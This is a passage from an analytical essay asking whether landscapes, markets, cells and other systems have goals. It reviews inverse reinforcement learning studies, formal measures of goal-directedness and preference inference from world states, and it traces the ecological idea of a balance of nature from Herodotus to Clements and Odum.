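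Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. A program that produces the true pair can apply the planner to the reward to get the policy, and a few more lines of code can turn the policy into any of these absurd pairs. The absurd pairs are therefore never much longer than the true one. They are probably shorter, because the true pair must also describe her biases in detail, such as how far an irrelevant number affects what she will pay, and why it affects her more for chocolate than for wine. That they are shorter is a conjecture, and the whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which a very short program produces the true pair. A related result needs no conjecture about human biases. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward gives the same behaviour with the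 opposite values, and adds almost nothing to the program's length.

The pair of fixed behaviour and zero reward describes a forest correctly but is absurd for the woman. A preference for short programs would rank this pair among the best candidates for the forest, but it would rank it equally high for the woman, so it wouldn't work as a test. It also wouldn't exclude the pair in which the forest greedily collects a reward for whatever happens, which is about as short. The woman and the forest differ in what would happen in other circumstances. If she stopped liking chocolate, her evenings would change, whereas the forest has no likes that could change.

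### Agent or device?

Dennett offers a more practical standard. He argues that we are justified in treating a system as having goals when doing so helps us predict what it will do. He calls this the intentional stance. He contrasts it with the physical stance, in which we predict a system's behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which we predict it from what its makers designed it to do. The intentional stance is useful for a chess computer, whose next move is hard to work out from its circuits but easier to guess by assuming it aims to win.

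Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this standard into a calculation. A "device" in their scheme is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, and an "agent" is a goal plus a tendency to take the best action for it, with some errors. They give each class a prior probability of one half and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | record) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

M(agent) is the probability of the record averaged over all candidate goals and error rates, and M(device) is its probability averaged over all candidate devices.

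They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid, with four coloured balloons as the candidate goals. A device could respond only to its own last move and the cell in front of it. The table gives the negative logarithm of M, so lower figures are better, and a difference of 1 means that M differs by a factor of about 2.7.

| Behaviour of the triangle | Device | Agent | Favoured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
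| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Changes target midway, if agents can switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Changes target midway, if they cannot | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

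The slow route still points to an agent because the balloon is hard to reach by accident. The two rows for a changing target describe the same path. If an analyst's list of agents leaves out people who change their minds, the analyst would conclude, with odds of about a trillion to one, that the triangle is a device.

In the paper's example of a falling stone, physics predicts the motion better than a goal does, because a wish to reach the ground doesn't explain why the stone's path is a parabola. The same should be true of a marble in a bowl, because a wish to be at the bottom wouldn't predict that the marble rolls past it and rocks back and forth before settling. But if the record shows only whether the marble is at the bottom, "it rolls downhill" and "it wants to be at the bottom" are about equally good descriptions. The marble then resembles a thermostat, which Dennett regards as the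 simplest artefact that can support the intentional stance.

The formulas from Orseau and colleagues are simple enough to apply by hand to the invented landscape of grass, shrub and forest, although the researchers did not test a forest themselves. Next year's cover counts as an action, and the three types of cover are the candidate goals. In this example, one patch goes from grass to shrub to forest and then stays forest, for 20 yearly changes in all, much like the untouched half of Broadbalk. Grass can't become forest in a single year, so the quickest route is through shrub.

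All 20 changes are then the best available for the goal "forest". This goal gives the record a probability of 1/21, averaged over every possible error rate. The goal has one-third of the prior, so M(agent) is about 1/63. The device has to learn a separate reaction to each type of cover. It gives a probability of 1/3 to the change from grass, 1/3 to the change from shrub and 1/190 to the eighteen years of staying forest, so M(device) is 1/1,710. The probability that the patch is an agent is therefore 96%. If the trees stand for a century, the odds that it is an agent rise to about 150 to 1.

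Disturbance reverses the result. In 100 patch-years with the settled landscape's usual mix of fires, windthrow and regrowth, the odds favour a device by tens of thousands to one. The test therefore classifies a wood as an agent when it is undisturbed and as a device when it is disturbed, though it has no goal in either case.

The result also depends on how many goals the analyst allows. If each change of cover can have its own reward, every device has a matching softmax agent that makes identical predictions. If the device and the agent in each pair have equal priors, the probability that the system is an agent stays at one half however long the record is.

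Orseau and colleagues consider weighting hypotheses by the length of their computer programs, but this creates new problems. Under one such scheme, a device can imitate any agent by including a program that runs it, which adds only a fixed amount to the device's length. Under another, which also penalises slow computation, everything may look like an agent because the time agents take to plan isn't penalised. As a remedy, they suggest doubling the penalty on the length of an agent's goal. They accept that the final probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge.

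### How much a goal helps prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, rate systems on a scale instead of sorting them into two classes. To use their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the analyst chooses a set of decisions and a target they might be aimed at. For every level of success at the target, the method finds the policy that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible. In simple cases this is a softmax policy. The score is the average log probability that the most predictive of these policies assigns to the real decisions, minus the average log probability under uniform guessing.

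In one example, a mouse has cheese to its left or its right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best softmax policy also does so 80% of the time, and its average log probability is −0.50. Uniform guessing gets −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. So does a mouse that always avoids the cheese, because this is just as unlikely to happen by accident. The score is zero for any target that the decisions can't affect.

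MEG also depends on how hard the target is to reach, because reaching a goal that many policies reach is little evidence that a policy was aiming at it. In a grid world with a cliff and a wind blowing towards it, optimal policies scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and between 17 and 21 when it was larger.

A marble closely fits the mouse example, although MacDermott and colleagues don't apply MEG to one. It starts to the left or right of the bottom, moves left or right, and either gets nearer or doesn't. If left and right count as its options, the marble scores 0.69, the same as a perfect mouse, because it always moves toward the bottom. If the analyst decides that the marble has only one option, the maximum score is log 1, which is zero.

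Suppose next year's cover is both the decision and the target in the settled landscape. The best softmax policy predicts the landscape's long-run shares regardless of the present cover, with an average log probability of −0.66. Uniform guessing among three options gets −1.10. The difference gives the landscape a score of 0.44, which is 40% of the maximum, while the mouse that finds its cheese four times in five gets 28% of its maximum.

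MacDermott and colleagues warn against scores of this kind because any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. They recommend targets that exclude those actions. This is easy for the mouse, whose movements are separate from the cheese, but in the landscape example the analyst has defined the action as the outcome. Choosing another target may not help. If each type of cover leaves a different amount of water in a stream below, the landscape also scores 0.44 for controlling the stream, even though the flow is a by-product.

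### Which behaviour comes from optimising?

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways in which a policy might arise. Someone could choose it at random from all possible policies, or choose a reward function at random and then find the best policy for it. Their score is a ratio:

G(π) = P(π | optimising a random reward) / P(π | random choice)

In another version, the random reward is sparse, so most states have almost no reward. These probabilities are hard to compute in large environments, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate the ratio. They first tried this on 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions each. The most informative feature was the number of self-loops, actions that leave the state unchanged. Policies with many self-loops were more likely to be random ones.

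Suppose a marble has three possible positions, left, bottom and right, and from each it can stay or move to either of the others. There are 27 deterministic policies. An optimiser with a random reward for each position always goes to the best one and stays there, so only three policies can result, each with a probability of 1/3. The marble's policy is one of them, since it goes to the bottom from either side and stays. Its ratio is (1/3)/(1/27) = 9. A marble on a flat tray, which stays wherever someone puts it, has a ratio of zero.

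To score a forest, the analyst has to ignore the disturbances, because the score needs a deterministic policy. Suppose grass always becomes shrub, shrub becomes forest and forest stays forest. If grass could also turn directly into forest, no optimiser with a reward for each type of cover would go through shrub, so the score is zero. If the analyst removes that option, the score at a discount factor of 0.9 is 5.7, and succession looks more like an optimiser's policy than a random one.

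Xu and Rivera's results in more complex settings are mixed. Classifiers could tell language models trained on sparse signals from those trained on dense signals, even when the models had trained on a different set of mathematics problems. But in a simulated taxi game, Xu and Rivera altered good policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and the classifiers rated the altered policies about as goal-directed as the originals.

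### Is it in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They say a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and a different model would give a different score. To show this, they vary the mouse example. In one version, a stone replaces the mouse, and since it can't move, its best behaviour is the same as random behaviour. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

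MEG works better on these cases than they suggest. They concede that the stone probably scores zero but are unsure about the black hole. If the target is just to end up in the hole, every policy does equally well, so the only prediction is a uniform guess, which scores zero.

But a marble in a bowl is rather like an object falling into a black hole. If the marble's "decision" is one small step, after which gravity takes over, it ends up at the bottom whichever step it takes and scores zero. If the target is getting nearer to the bottom on the next step, it scores 0.69. Both descriptions of the marble are accurate, so Rajcic and Søgaard's general point still holds, even though the black hole is a poor example of it.

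Behavior may also not show how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just an end to its hunger, and a single run doesn't show which. An analyst who thought a landscape had a goal would have the same trouble deciding whether that goal was woodland, shade or undisturbed soil.

Examining a system's internals may not show whether it pursues a goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and classifiers applied to the networks' weights could not distinguish between the tasks. This evidence is limited because, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, other classifiers might have succeeded.

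The tests' designers can accept much of this. Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative, and MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as measuring the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Once an analyst has fixed the hypotheses, which of them predicts best is a factual question. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves allow that the measures can be useful in suitable settings if people state their assumptions.

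A mouse is a suitable case because anyone can check the most important assumption by watching it sometimes turn left and sometimes turn right. Nobody can check a forest's list of options this way, so the objection is much more serious for forests than for mice.

### Blocking the usual path

Both a goal and a mechanism can often explain a system's recorded path, but the two explanations predict different behavior when somebody blocks that path. A mouse that wants cheese will look for a way around a new wall, while a mouse that has only learned to turn left will keep turning left. A marble rolling down the side of a bowl may stop at a new dent halfway down and never reach the bottom.

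Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2023) built a definition of agency on this idea. According to MacDermott and colleagues, they define an agent as a system that adapts to changes in how its environment works. One weakness is that the analyst must label some variables as "mechanisms", and these labels can change the result. Under the definition, the mouse example contains an agent if the labels are included but not if they are left out, even though the causal structure is essentially the same.

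MEG, a measure of goal-directedness, can give two almost identical policies very different scores if one early difference leads them into different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues think interventions could correct this. Testing a system under changed conditions might separate its real goals from ones that happen to predict its behavior well in familiar conditions.

Failing such a test doesn't prove that a system has no goal, since a hungry mouse may fail to reach food only because it can't climb the wall. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) that reduces this problem. It first measures what an agent can do and then checks how fully the agent uses those capabilities for a task.

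Passing the test does not prove that a system pursues a goal either, because a self-restoring equilibrium can also get around obstacles. A marble that hits a peg may roll round it and carry on to the bottom. At Broadbalk, after more than a century of clearing, staff still have to cut woody plants every year. If someone kept out seeds carried by the wind, birds might bring others, and stumps might sprout again. In the Connecticut woodland, the loss of many oaks left more light for birch and maple, which kept the stand a wood. An observer could call this persistence, or even a change of plan.

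A better experiment changes the consequences of the behaviour and leaves the immediate conditions alone. If cutting made the saplings multiply, Rothamsted's staff would presumably notice and try something else, as they did when nettles appeared in 1986. Young birches, however, would grow into a gap even if a denser stand were certain to burn down the following summer. The test also excludes some simple systems that many people would say have goals. For example, a thermostat wired by mistake to a cooler would keep switching the cooler on as the room got colder.

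## What have researchers read into tumours, markets, animals and rooms?

Researchers have inferred rewards from tumour DNA, swimming algae, stock prices and simulated rooms. Some of the results predict behaviour fairly well, and most match what specialists already believed. But the researchers generally assume that the system behaves almost optimally. When they test their methods in simulation, they usually simulate agents that have a reward. Only one result, from simulated particles that copy their neighbours, shows what such a method returns for a system without preferences.

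### Tumours and cancer cells

A tumour contains several genetically distinct groups of cells, called subclones, which descend from one another through further mutations. Kalantari, Nelson and Chia (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Advancing Cancer Research*, treated these lines of descent as records of expert decisions. They took DNA sequences from the tumours of 27 people with colorectal cancer, used software to reconstruct each tumour's family tree, and counted every path from the root of a tree to a tip as an "expert demonstration". The DNA from one tumour usually fits many trees equally well, so the 27 tumours yielded 215,000 paths, or about 8,000 per tumour. Most of these must be competing reconstructions of the same history.

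The model has 144 states, each a combination of twelve yes-or-no features that summarise which signalling pathways have mutations. An action is a mutation in one of 1,084 genes known to drive the disease. Under the most probable reward function, the best policy was a mutation in the gene APC in normal tissue, then in KRAS, then in SMAD4. These are the first three steps of the "Vogelgram", a well-known sequence of mutations and disease stages based on work by Fearon and Vogelstein in 1990.

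This match is encouraging but weak evidence for the reward, because all three genes were on the list of actions from the start and the sequence had been described thirty years earlier. Kalantari and colleagues say that their method outperforms statistics based on how often each mutation occurs, but the experiments they report compare it only with another IRL method. In those experiments, the researchers set the rewards of artificial agents on an 8 × 8 grid. The program matched paths to the right agents with a score of 0.93 out of 1, or 0.90 when some agents supplied far more paths than others. So it can recover a reward that exists, but these experiments did not test what it does when there is none.

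The argument for calling a tumour an expert is that natural selection removes cells with unhelpful mutations, so the survivors' histories must have been close to optimal. The paper accordingly calls cancer "a complex decision-making process". But a cell doesn't choose its mutations. They happen at random, as the paper also says, and competition removes most of the less successful cells before a surgeon takes a sample. The inferred reward may still be a useful measure of how much a mutation helps a cell survive and multiply at a given stage. However, a gene that merely mutates easily would also appear in many paths, and a softmax model could assign it a high reward as a result.

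*Integrating inverse reinforcement learning into data-driven mechanistic computational models* (2024) extends the idea from tumours to single cells. It proposes that cells in complex tissues can behave as reward-maximising agents, and that differences in how they perceive rewards explain why genetically identical cells respond differently to the same drug or signal. A cell's state includes its size, location and internal signalling, and its actions include moving, dividing and dying. In one proposed study, the researchers would assume that cells that died had benefited the living ones, and look for rewards that explain the deaths.

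The article also describes an analysis of 1,332 breast cancer cells, recorded over 361 time steps as they moved through a gradient of a chemical attractant. The state was a cell's velocity, and the actions were changes in two signalling proteins. The inferred reward was highest for moving up the gradient at a fairly high speed, which agrees with what biologists know about these cells. The method relies on a conjectured equivalence between Markov decision processes and the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how particles drift and diffuse. That equation also describes smoke in a draught, so the method would presumably infer a reward for moving with the draught if it were applied to smoke.

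Another example in the article shows that a reward can leave out the mechanism behind a behaviour. After a dose of ultraviolet light, some cells die and others survive. Miura and colleagues (2018) traced the difference to an enzyme that blocks the signal for cell death. According to the article, IRL could not have identified this enzyme, because the microscope recordings did not capture it. IRL would have found that cells in which a particular protein is active tend to survive, a good clue about where to look for the mechanism.

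The researchers present reward-seeking as a hypothesis, accept that some differences between cells are probably random, and want new experiments to test any inferred reward. They also expect IRL to rigorously test whether cells pursue rewards. This seems too hopeful, since some reward will fit almost any set of recorded actions. An experiment that changes a cell's surroundings could show that a particular reward predicts the cell's behaviour badly, but a reward that predicts it well would not rule out a purely chemical explanation.

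### Algae, guppies and particles

*Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled green alga, swims towards light in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a new direction. In *Implementation of reinforcement learning in chemical reaction networks*, Tang, Sergeant-Perthuis and Colliaux (2026) inferred a reward from 30 recorded tracks. The state was the cell's heading relative to the light, divided into five ranges, and the two actions were running and tumbling. They labelled an interval a tumble if the cell had almost stopped and was turning sharply. The inferred reward was highest when the cell faced the light.

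Tang and colleagues tested the inferred reward on four tracks they had kept out of the fitting, comparing the headings in those tracks with those of simulated cells that followed the reward. The difference was 0.046 on a measure where 0 means identical distributions. But a mechanical simulation, in which a cell tumbles more often the further it points away from the light, produced headings much like those of the cells that followed the reward. Tang and colleagues describe the two approaches as comparable on these data.

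The reward was worse at reproducing tumbling. Real cells tumbled in 2.7% of time steps, while the simulated reward-seekers tumbled in 50%. Reducing the noise in the reward-seekers' choices lowered their rate to 1.2% but raised the difference in headings from 0.046 to 0.101. The simplest mechanical model had a tumbling rate of 3.8%, closer to that of the real cells than either version of the reward-seekers.

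The paper's larger claim is that tumbling is a form of curiosity, a way for the cell to gather information about where the light is. However, curiosity had no weight in the model when the researchers inferred the reward from the recorded tracks. The tracks therefore offer little support for that claim, although they are consistent with a cell that in some sense prefers to face the light. An alga senses light and adjusts its course, so a simple goal is more plausible for an alga than for a forest.

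Fish are an even better case, because few people doubt that a guppy can pursue a goal. Schafer and colleagues used 26 recordings of groups of ten guppies, which experimenters had released into a square tank with a sheltered corner opposite. A fish's state combined the angle between its heading and the group's average direction with the angle between its heading and the shelter. They modelled each fish as choosing the probabilities of its next state instead of separate actions, as in the linearly solvable model. The inferred costs were lowest when a fish swam in the same direction as the group, and they varied less with the direction of the shelter. Schafer and colleagues concluded that the guppies valued moving together more than heading for shelter.

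The conclusion was similar under two assumptions about the fishes' passive dynamics, unlike the conclusions about the invented landscape. But the recordings stop when the first fish reaches the shelter, so they can't show how much a guppy values being there. The costs were also lowest when the shelter was about 45° to a fish's right, apparently because many fish first crossed the tank to the left. The model represents this feature of their route as a preference.

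To test the method, Schafer and colleagues simulated 200 agents with known costs and recovered those costs accurately. They based the costs on Sošić and colleagues (2017), who studied a standard model of flocking in which each particle takes the average direction of its neighbours, plus some random error. The rule contains no preference and takes no account of consequences. Sošić and colleagues nevertheless applied an inverse method to the particles' movements and estimated that the cost was lowest when a particle pointed the same way as its neighbours. This accurately summarises how the particles move, but it is wrong as a statement of what they want.

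### A market as one trader

Halperin and Feldshteyn (2018), in *Market Self-Learning of Signals, Impact and Optimal Trading*, treat a stock market as a single agent of limited rationality, which they identify with the "Invisible Hand". The agent is the sum of all the traders. Its state consists of the value held in each stock and a set of outside signals, and its actions are the traders' combined purchases and sales. Market data don't reveal these combined actions, and it is hard to say what they would be, since whenever one trader buys a share, another sells it.

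The researchers decided in advance that the reward would take the form of expected return minus penalties for risk, trading fees and the effect of trades on prices, as in a standard theory of how a cautious investor should choose a portfolio. Their approach builds on the Black–Litterman model, which defines the combined portfolio of all investors as optimal. They then only had to infer the market's risk aversion and how rational it is, without considering the possibility that it has no objective.

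For their experiments, Halperin and Feldshteyn simplified the agent's policy so that it always trades a fixed fraction of each stock's current value. They also assumed that larger trades lower a stock's return. Together these assumptions make a stock grow more slowly as it gets larger, which leads to the equation

Δx = κx(θ − x) + noise

where x is the stock's total value, θ is the level at which growth stops, and κ sets how fast x returns to that level. Without the noise, the same equation describes a population growing towards a limit. The level θ depends on whichever signals the analyst supplies.

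Halperin and Feldshteyn fitted this equation to daily values of the companies in the Dow Jones index from 2010 to 2017. When they used each stock's actual return for the following day as a signal, the estimates were stable, as they should be with perfect foresight. When they used two moving averages of past values instead, the estimates were less stable and κ was occasionally negative, meaning that a stock was moving away from its supposed level. They left for later work the estimates of risk aversion and rationality, the two quantities that would describe the market's preferences.

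Halperin and Feldshteyn call the agent "goal-oriented", compare it to a mind and refer to θ as a "target" price. But they also say that once they have the equation, they can "forget" how they derived it and treat it as an ordinary statistical model. That seems the better reading of their results. An investor could use the equation to forecast prices without believing that the market is trying to reach θ.

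### Preferences in the state of a room

The studies described so far used records of change, but Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, infer preferences from a single snapshot. They observe that when a robot starts work in a home, the person who lives there has already arranged it to suit her. If a fragile vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, she has probably been careful to walk round it.

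Their algorithm is Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting in the room for T steps and choosing her actions by a softmax rule. For a candidate reward θ, the probability of the present state s₀ is

p(s₀|θ) = Σ p(past|θ)

where the sum runs over every possible past that ends in s₀. The probability of each past combines the chance that Alice would act that way with the chance that the room would respond that way. The program then improves θ in small steps. For each past, it calculates which change to θ would make that past more probable. It averages these changes, giving more weight to the pasts that are more probable given the present state, and repeats the process with the new θ.

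A simplified calculation shows why an intact vase is evidence that Alice cares about it. Suppose she has crossed the room ten times, each time choosing between two equally short routes, one of which goes through the vase. If she didn't care about the vase, she would choose each route half the time, and the vase would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving all ten crossings. If she cared enough to walk round it 98% of the time, that chance would be 82%. An intact vase is therefore about 840 times as probable if she cares.

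Things that happen without effort from Alice influence the result much less. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, give the example of dust on the vase. Dust would settle under most reward functions, so it is weak evidence of what Alice wants. A basket of apples beside a tree is stronger evidence, because somebody must have picked them.

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small simulated rooms, where the robot had an incomplete description of its task. They compared RLSP with a robot that followed the description literally, one that also avoided changing anything, and one that avoided making other states unreachable. In these tests, RLSP was given Alice's starting point.

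| Room | Literal task | Avoid changes | Keep states reachable | RLSP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vase in the robot's way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Breakable toy train that keeps moving | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, with no stated task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train that needs a battery, as stated in the task | Succeeds | Partly | Partly | Succeeds |
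| Train that needs a battery, not stated in the task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

RLSP did well, but it also inferred some preferences that Alice did not have. In the first room it gave carpets a small positive reward, because her likely routes happened to cross them. In the battery rooms it inferred that she disliked batteries, because one was missing and the train was running. These errors did no harm in the tests.

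### A place nobody arranged

All of this depends on Alice having been there. Suppose a robot with RLSP lands on an uninhabited island and finds a wood. It assumes that Alice has lived there for ten years and could have cleared the trees in any of them. Each year, the chance that she would have left them standing is about 50% if she is indifferent and 98% if she likes the wood. As with the vase, the wood's survival is therefore about 840 times as probable if she likes it as if she is indifferent. If the robot assumes twenty years, the ratio is about 700,000.

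This would happen even if the robot knew that trees grow without help. The robot would not credit Alice with planting them, but it would still treat the fact that she never cut them down as evidence. If it instead assumed that nobody had ever been on the island, the wood would be equally probable under every reward, and the robot would learn nothing about anyone's preferences.

The test with the distant vase comes close to this situation. When RLSP was given Alice's starting point, it correctly inferred that she would never have gone near the vase. The intact vase was therefore almost no evidence of what she wanted, and the robot broke it. When RLSP treated every starting point as equally likely, some of the possible pasts took her close to the vase, and the robot avoided it. Shah and colleagues count this as an improvement, and in that room it was, because Alice did want the vase intact.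 But the evidence came from pasts that had not happened, and on the island every past that includes Alice is one of these.

Mistakes about how the world works can also lead an observer to infer preferences that nobody has. Shah and colleagues assume that the robot knows how its surroundings work, and they note that without this knowledge it is hard to tell whether a person produced a feature. If the robot on the island finds a beaver dam but knows nothing about beavers, it will conclude that Alice wants a pond, by the same reasoning that works for the basket of apples.

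The opposite error, missing a real preference, is also possible. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but RLSP would not infer this because no human effort put the oxygen there. Shah and colleagues give this example and say the problem may matter more for AI systems that are more capable than household robots.

These errors matter because the robot acts on the result. RLSP assumes that Alice was aiming for the state it observes, so it is likely to give that state the highest reward. In the experiments, the robot adds this reward to the one for its stated task and looks for a plan that scores well on both. On the island, it would try to keep the wood as it was on the day the robot landed. Alice's wishes give it no reason to do this, though there may be other good reasons to protect the wood.

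*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to simulated robots with too many possible pasts to list. Its method, Deep RLSP, learns to run the simulation backwards by estimating which action probably led to a given state and which state came before that action. It then simulates forwards from where the backward run ended, using the current guess at the reward. If the backward runs contain more of some feature than the forward runs, Deep RLSP raises that feature's reward.

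Deep RLSP learned to perform a task fairly well from a few states of a robot that had already learned it. In some cases it imitated a skill, such as balancing a two-legged "cheetah" on its front leg, from a single state. Each state included the speed of every joint as well as its position, which made the problem easier than working from a photograph.

Lindner and colleagues say the method must separate what a person designed from what she couldn't control. Their experiments test this only weakly, because every state came from a policy trained for a purpose. They also warn that with so little data, a very flexible reward could give 1 to the observed state and 0 to everything else. To avoid this, they restrict the reward to a weighted sum of features the program has learned separately. The present state can mislead even in a real home. If Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean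 it, the mess doesn't show how clean he would like it to be.

### Prediction without a purpose

A defender of this research could accept every point about purpose and still use the inferred rewards, because a reward can predict behaviour well without being anyone's aim, just as potential energy predicts where a marble will come to rest. Ng and Russell gave a similar reason for IRL in 2000, writing that a reward function is often a much more compact description of behaviour than a policy. Rawat and Rust also cite the success of inferred rewards in guiding self-driving vehicles through places the vehicles had not encountered before.

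How much a prediction supports a fitted reward depends on what the analyst predicts. Reproducing the data used for fitting gives very little support, because any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability has some reward that fits it. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a version of this result for policies that change from step to step. A fitted reward may also be a longer description than the table of probabilities it was fitted to. The invented landscape, for example, needed more rewards than it had independent probabilities.

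Predicting new data from the same conditions is better evidence, because it shows that the pattern is stable. Tang and colleagues held out four tracks, which provide some evidence of this kind. But a mechanical rule that captures the same pattern will also predict those data, so successful prediction favours the inferred reward only if the reward predicts better than such a rule.

The most demanding use is predicting what would happen if circumstances changed, such as an agent losing one of its options. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) develops methods for this and explains that the analyst must first add another restriction, such as fixing the reward of one reference action in every state. Data from several environments can also help. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 proof that watching an agent in sufficiently different environments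 can guarantee good predictions in others, even if the reward remains partly unknown.

If an inferred reward keeps predicting correctly in new conditions, it has captured something that stays the same when behaviour changes. That is a discovery, but it doesn't establish that the system has a purpose, because potential energy also predicts where a marble will settle in a new bowl.

Evidence that a system has a purpose has to include some independent reason to think it wants anything. Such a reason exists for the mice in Ashwood and colleagues (2022), which inferred different rewards in a maze for mice that had been deprived of water and mice that had not. Anyone can check that a mouse deprived of water will drink. Nobody has a comparable way to create a want in a stock market and check that it is there.

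Even strong evidence that a system has a purpose would not show that anyone should help achieve it. Accurate predictions would be equally useful to the researchers who propose rewards for cancer cells, who want to use them to make death more likely for cells that would otherwise multiply, and to Shah and colleagues, who want their robot to protect whatever the inferred reward favours.

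## Why did ecologists believe in a balance of nature, and why did they give it up?

People saw purposes in nature long before they had programs that infer objectives. Naturalists, and later ecologists, noticed that animal numbers often stay roughly the same and that vegetation often grows back after a fire. Many concluded that nature has a balance, a state it tends toward and ought to return to. The observations were often sound, but the idea that nature ought to return to this state came first from religion and later from comparisons with organisms and machines. By 1990 many ecologists had dropped the belief, mainly because long records showed much change and few clear cases of return.

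### Providence, organisms and machines

Frank Egerton's *Changing Concepts of the Balance of Nature* (1973) traces the idea from antiquity into modern ecology. In the fifth century BC the Greek historian Herodotus wrote that hares breed quickly, while a lioness bears only one cub in her life. He credited divine providence with making timid and edible animals prolific so that predators would not eat them all. By 1713 the English clergyman William Derham was writing about a "balance of the animal world", which depended on a just proportion between how fast animals breed and how long they live.

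Herodotus was wrong about lionesses, but it is broadly true that heavily hunted animals have many young. The norm came from the further belief that a creator had chosen the proportions of animals, which made those proportions right. If a creator did arrange the animals, it is reasonable to treat their numbers as evidence of what the creator wanted, just as an intact vase in a busy room is evidence of what its owner wants. Later naturalists dropped the designer from their explanations and so lost their reason for thinking that the usual numbers were the right ones, but many of them continued to think so.

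The most influential scientific version of the belief came from *Plant succession* (Clements, 1916). Frederic Clements, an American botanist, had seen that bare or abandoned ground often passes through a recognisable series of plant communities, which ecologists call succession, and that different starting points in one climate often lead to similar vegetation. He called the last stage the climax and held that the climate determines what it will be.

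Clements also thought that a plant community is a kind of organism that arises, grows, matures and reproduces, and that the climax is its adult form. An adult form provides a standard by which a sapling is immature and a stunted oak is defective. On this view a field of weeds was an immature or arrested community, although people had observed only that weeds grew there. His evidence that communities reproduce was that they regrow through the same stages after a fire or clearing, but this regrowth comes from individual plants' seeds and stumps.

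Eugene Odum, an American ecologist, relied more on energy accounts than on the comparison with an organism. In a young ecosystem, plants produce more organic matter than all the organisms use up in respiration, so living material accumulates. As it accumulates, respiration rises until it roughly equals production and growth stops. Something like this has to happen eventually, because no forest can keep adding wood forever. *La estrategia de desarrollo de los ecosistemas* (Odum, 1969), the Spanish edition of *The Strategy of Ecosystem Development*, presents succession as a basis for resolving the conflict between people and nature.

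Odum introduced the norm by describing ecosystem development as a "strategy". He wrote that ecosystems develop towards greater control of their surroundings, greater protection from disturbance, and higher values of several quantities that systems ecologists later treated as goals. He acknowledged that most ideas about ecosystem development rested either on descriptive records of change or on highly theoretical assumptions.

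Ecologists also took a standard from machines. According to O'Neill, in *Is It Time to Bury the Ecosystem Concept?*, the ecosystem concept rests on a "machine analogy" from systems analysis, which is hard to reconcile with systems that may operate far from equilibrium. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, had already explained why the analogy misleads. Engineers have good reason to watch for departures from a device's "performance goal" because they designed the device for a specific task, but ecologists applied the same methods to systems that nobody had given a goal.

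### How a common state becomes a proper one

In *Evolution, Population Thinking, and Essentialism* (1980), the philosopher Elliott Sober gave the name "natural state model" to the reasoning these theories share. In this model, each kind of thing has one natural state, and will be in it unless something interferes. In Aristotle's physics, for example, a stone's natural place is the centre of the world. A stone falls towards it, and if a stone stays on a shelf, the explanation is that the shelf is in the way. Aristotle thought that animals likewise develop towards the form of their species, and he counted those that turn out differently as monsters.

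Clements's theory fits this model closely. In it, each climate has one climax, vegetation follows a fixed path towards it, and fires, storms and ploughs interfere. An ecologist who follows the theory might start by noticing that most undisturbed ground in a region is forest. She then assumes that land left alone becomes forest, so that only the treeless ground seems to need explaining, and she treats whatever explains it, perhaps a fire, as interference. Because interfering with something means stopping what was supposed to happen, it now seems obvious to her that the land ought to be forest, even though she has observed only trees, treeless ground and fires.

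In the invented landscape of grass, shrub and forest, what counts as interference depends on which state is considered natural. An ecologist could say that fires interfere with the forest or that spreading trees interfere with the grass, and the landscape's probabilities would be the same either way. The analyst had to make the same choice when choosing the landscape's passive dynamics.

The model is also hard to refute. A grassland that persists in a climate that should produce forest doesn't count against it, because the model assumes that something is holding the vegetation back. Clements eventually had names for such cases, including "subclimax" for vegetation stuck at an earlier stage and "disclimax" for vegetation maintained by disturbance. *Methods and metaphors in community ecology*, in discussing definitions of stability, advises suspicion of any definition that lets people settle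 an important empirical question without looking, and that advice applies to this model too.

### Gleason's ponds

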